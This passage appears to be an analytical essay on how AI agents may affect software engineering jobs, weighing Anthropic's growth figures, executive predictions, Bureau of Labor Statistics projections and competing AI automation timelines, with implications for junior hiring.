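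Anthropic's hiring is a poor guide to hiring at an insurer or a council, mainly because Anthropic is growing so fast. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, but the company still had to triple its staff. If an insurer's revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold while its revenue grew by 5%, it would need only 22 of every 100 current employees. Insurers have no reason to expect such a rise, because Anthropic sells the use of models that run on computers. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in those six months and $3.2 billion on staff.

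The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that Anthropic's median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Such a company has few 20-year-old programs to maintain and few staff with old habits. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a striking study of its own product shortly before an expected public share offering. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the company's motives and framing.

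### What AI executives predicted

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish by January 2027 at the latest. With a month left, whether he was right depends on the measure. Agents at Anthropic work far more hours than the employees who direct them, but they spend much of a session waiting for those employees, so they are not doing the job from start to finish. In that forecast, Amodei described what AI could do and did not predict that engineers would lose their jobs.

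Amodei's colleague Boris Cherny suggested that the title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026. That looks wrong, since OpenAI was advertising for software engineers in August and US software postings in October were well above their 2025 low.

In May 2025, Amodei also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. At a steady rate, employment in those jobs would have to fall by 0.83 percentage points of its starting level each month. The closest measure is the employment gap for US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, which widened by about 0.4 points a month between July 2025 and June 2026. That is about half the required pace, and AI may not have caused all of it. But the prediction runs until 2030, and the losses wouldn't have to be steady.

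### Official projections and AI timelines

In its latest projection, from August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers and testers to grow 10%, from 1,905,400 in 2025 to 2,090,800 in 2035. It expects demand to come from AI software, robotics, connected devices, electric vehicles and spending on computer security. These are all reasons to want more software, but they don't address how much labour agents will save.

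However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its forecast. It previously projected growth of 15% between 2024 and 2034, or 287,900 extra jobs. It now projects 185,400 extra jobs between 2025 and 2035, and its projected employment for 2035 is 92,600 jobs lower than its earlier projection for 2034. Growth would have to speed up to meet even the new forecast, because the bureau's figures show an increase of only 9,900 jobs between 2024 and 2025, about half the yearly average it now expects.

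The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Agents would then match the best engineers. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

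Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. They converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then extended several trends. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and one based on how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

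The methods share evidence, much of it about one company, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Lifland and colleagues also haven't settled why their earlier model was wrong. They had already brought their dates forward in April, when Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). After moving so much within a year, their forecasts could move again in either direction.

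Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo later in November and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thinks better AI would use those resources so much more efficiently that progress would probably speed up a great deal, and he puts the chance of this over the next three years above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in such a speed-up and puts the chance at 10–20%.

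Erdil has a longer timeline but still expects agents to improve. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam (a large online games shop) and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Agents could take over review and maintenance many years before 2040.

The two timelines lead to opposite advice about hiring juniors. If Kokotajlo is right, a department that halves its junior hiring in 2026 will never notice a shortage of experienced engineers. If full automation takes until 2040 and agents remain poor at review and maintenance for most of that time, the same cut causes a shortage that begins around 2031 and worsens until 2040.
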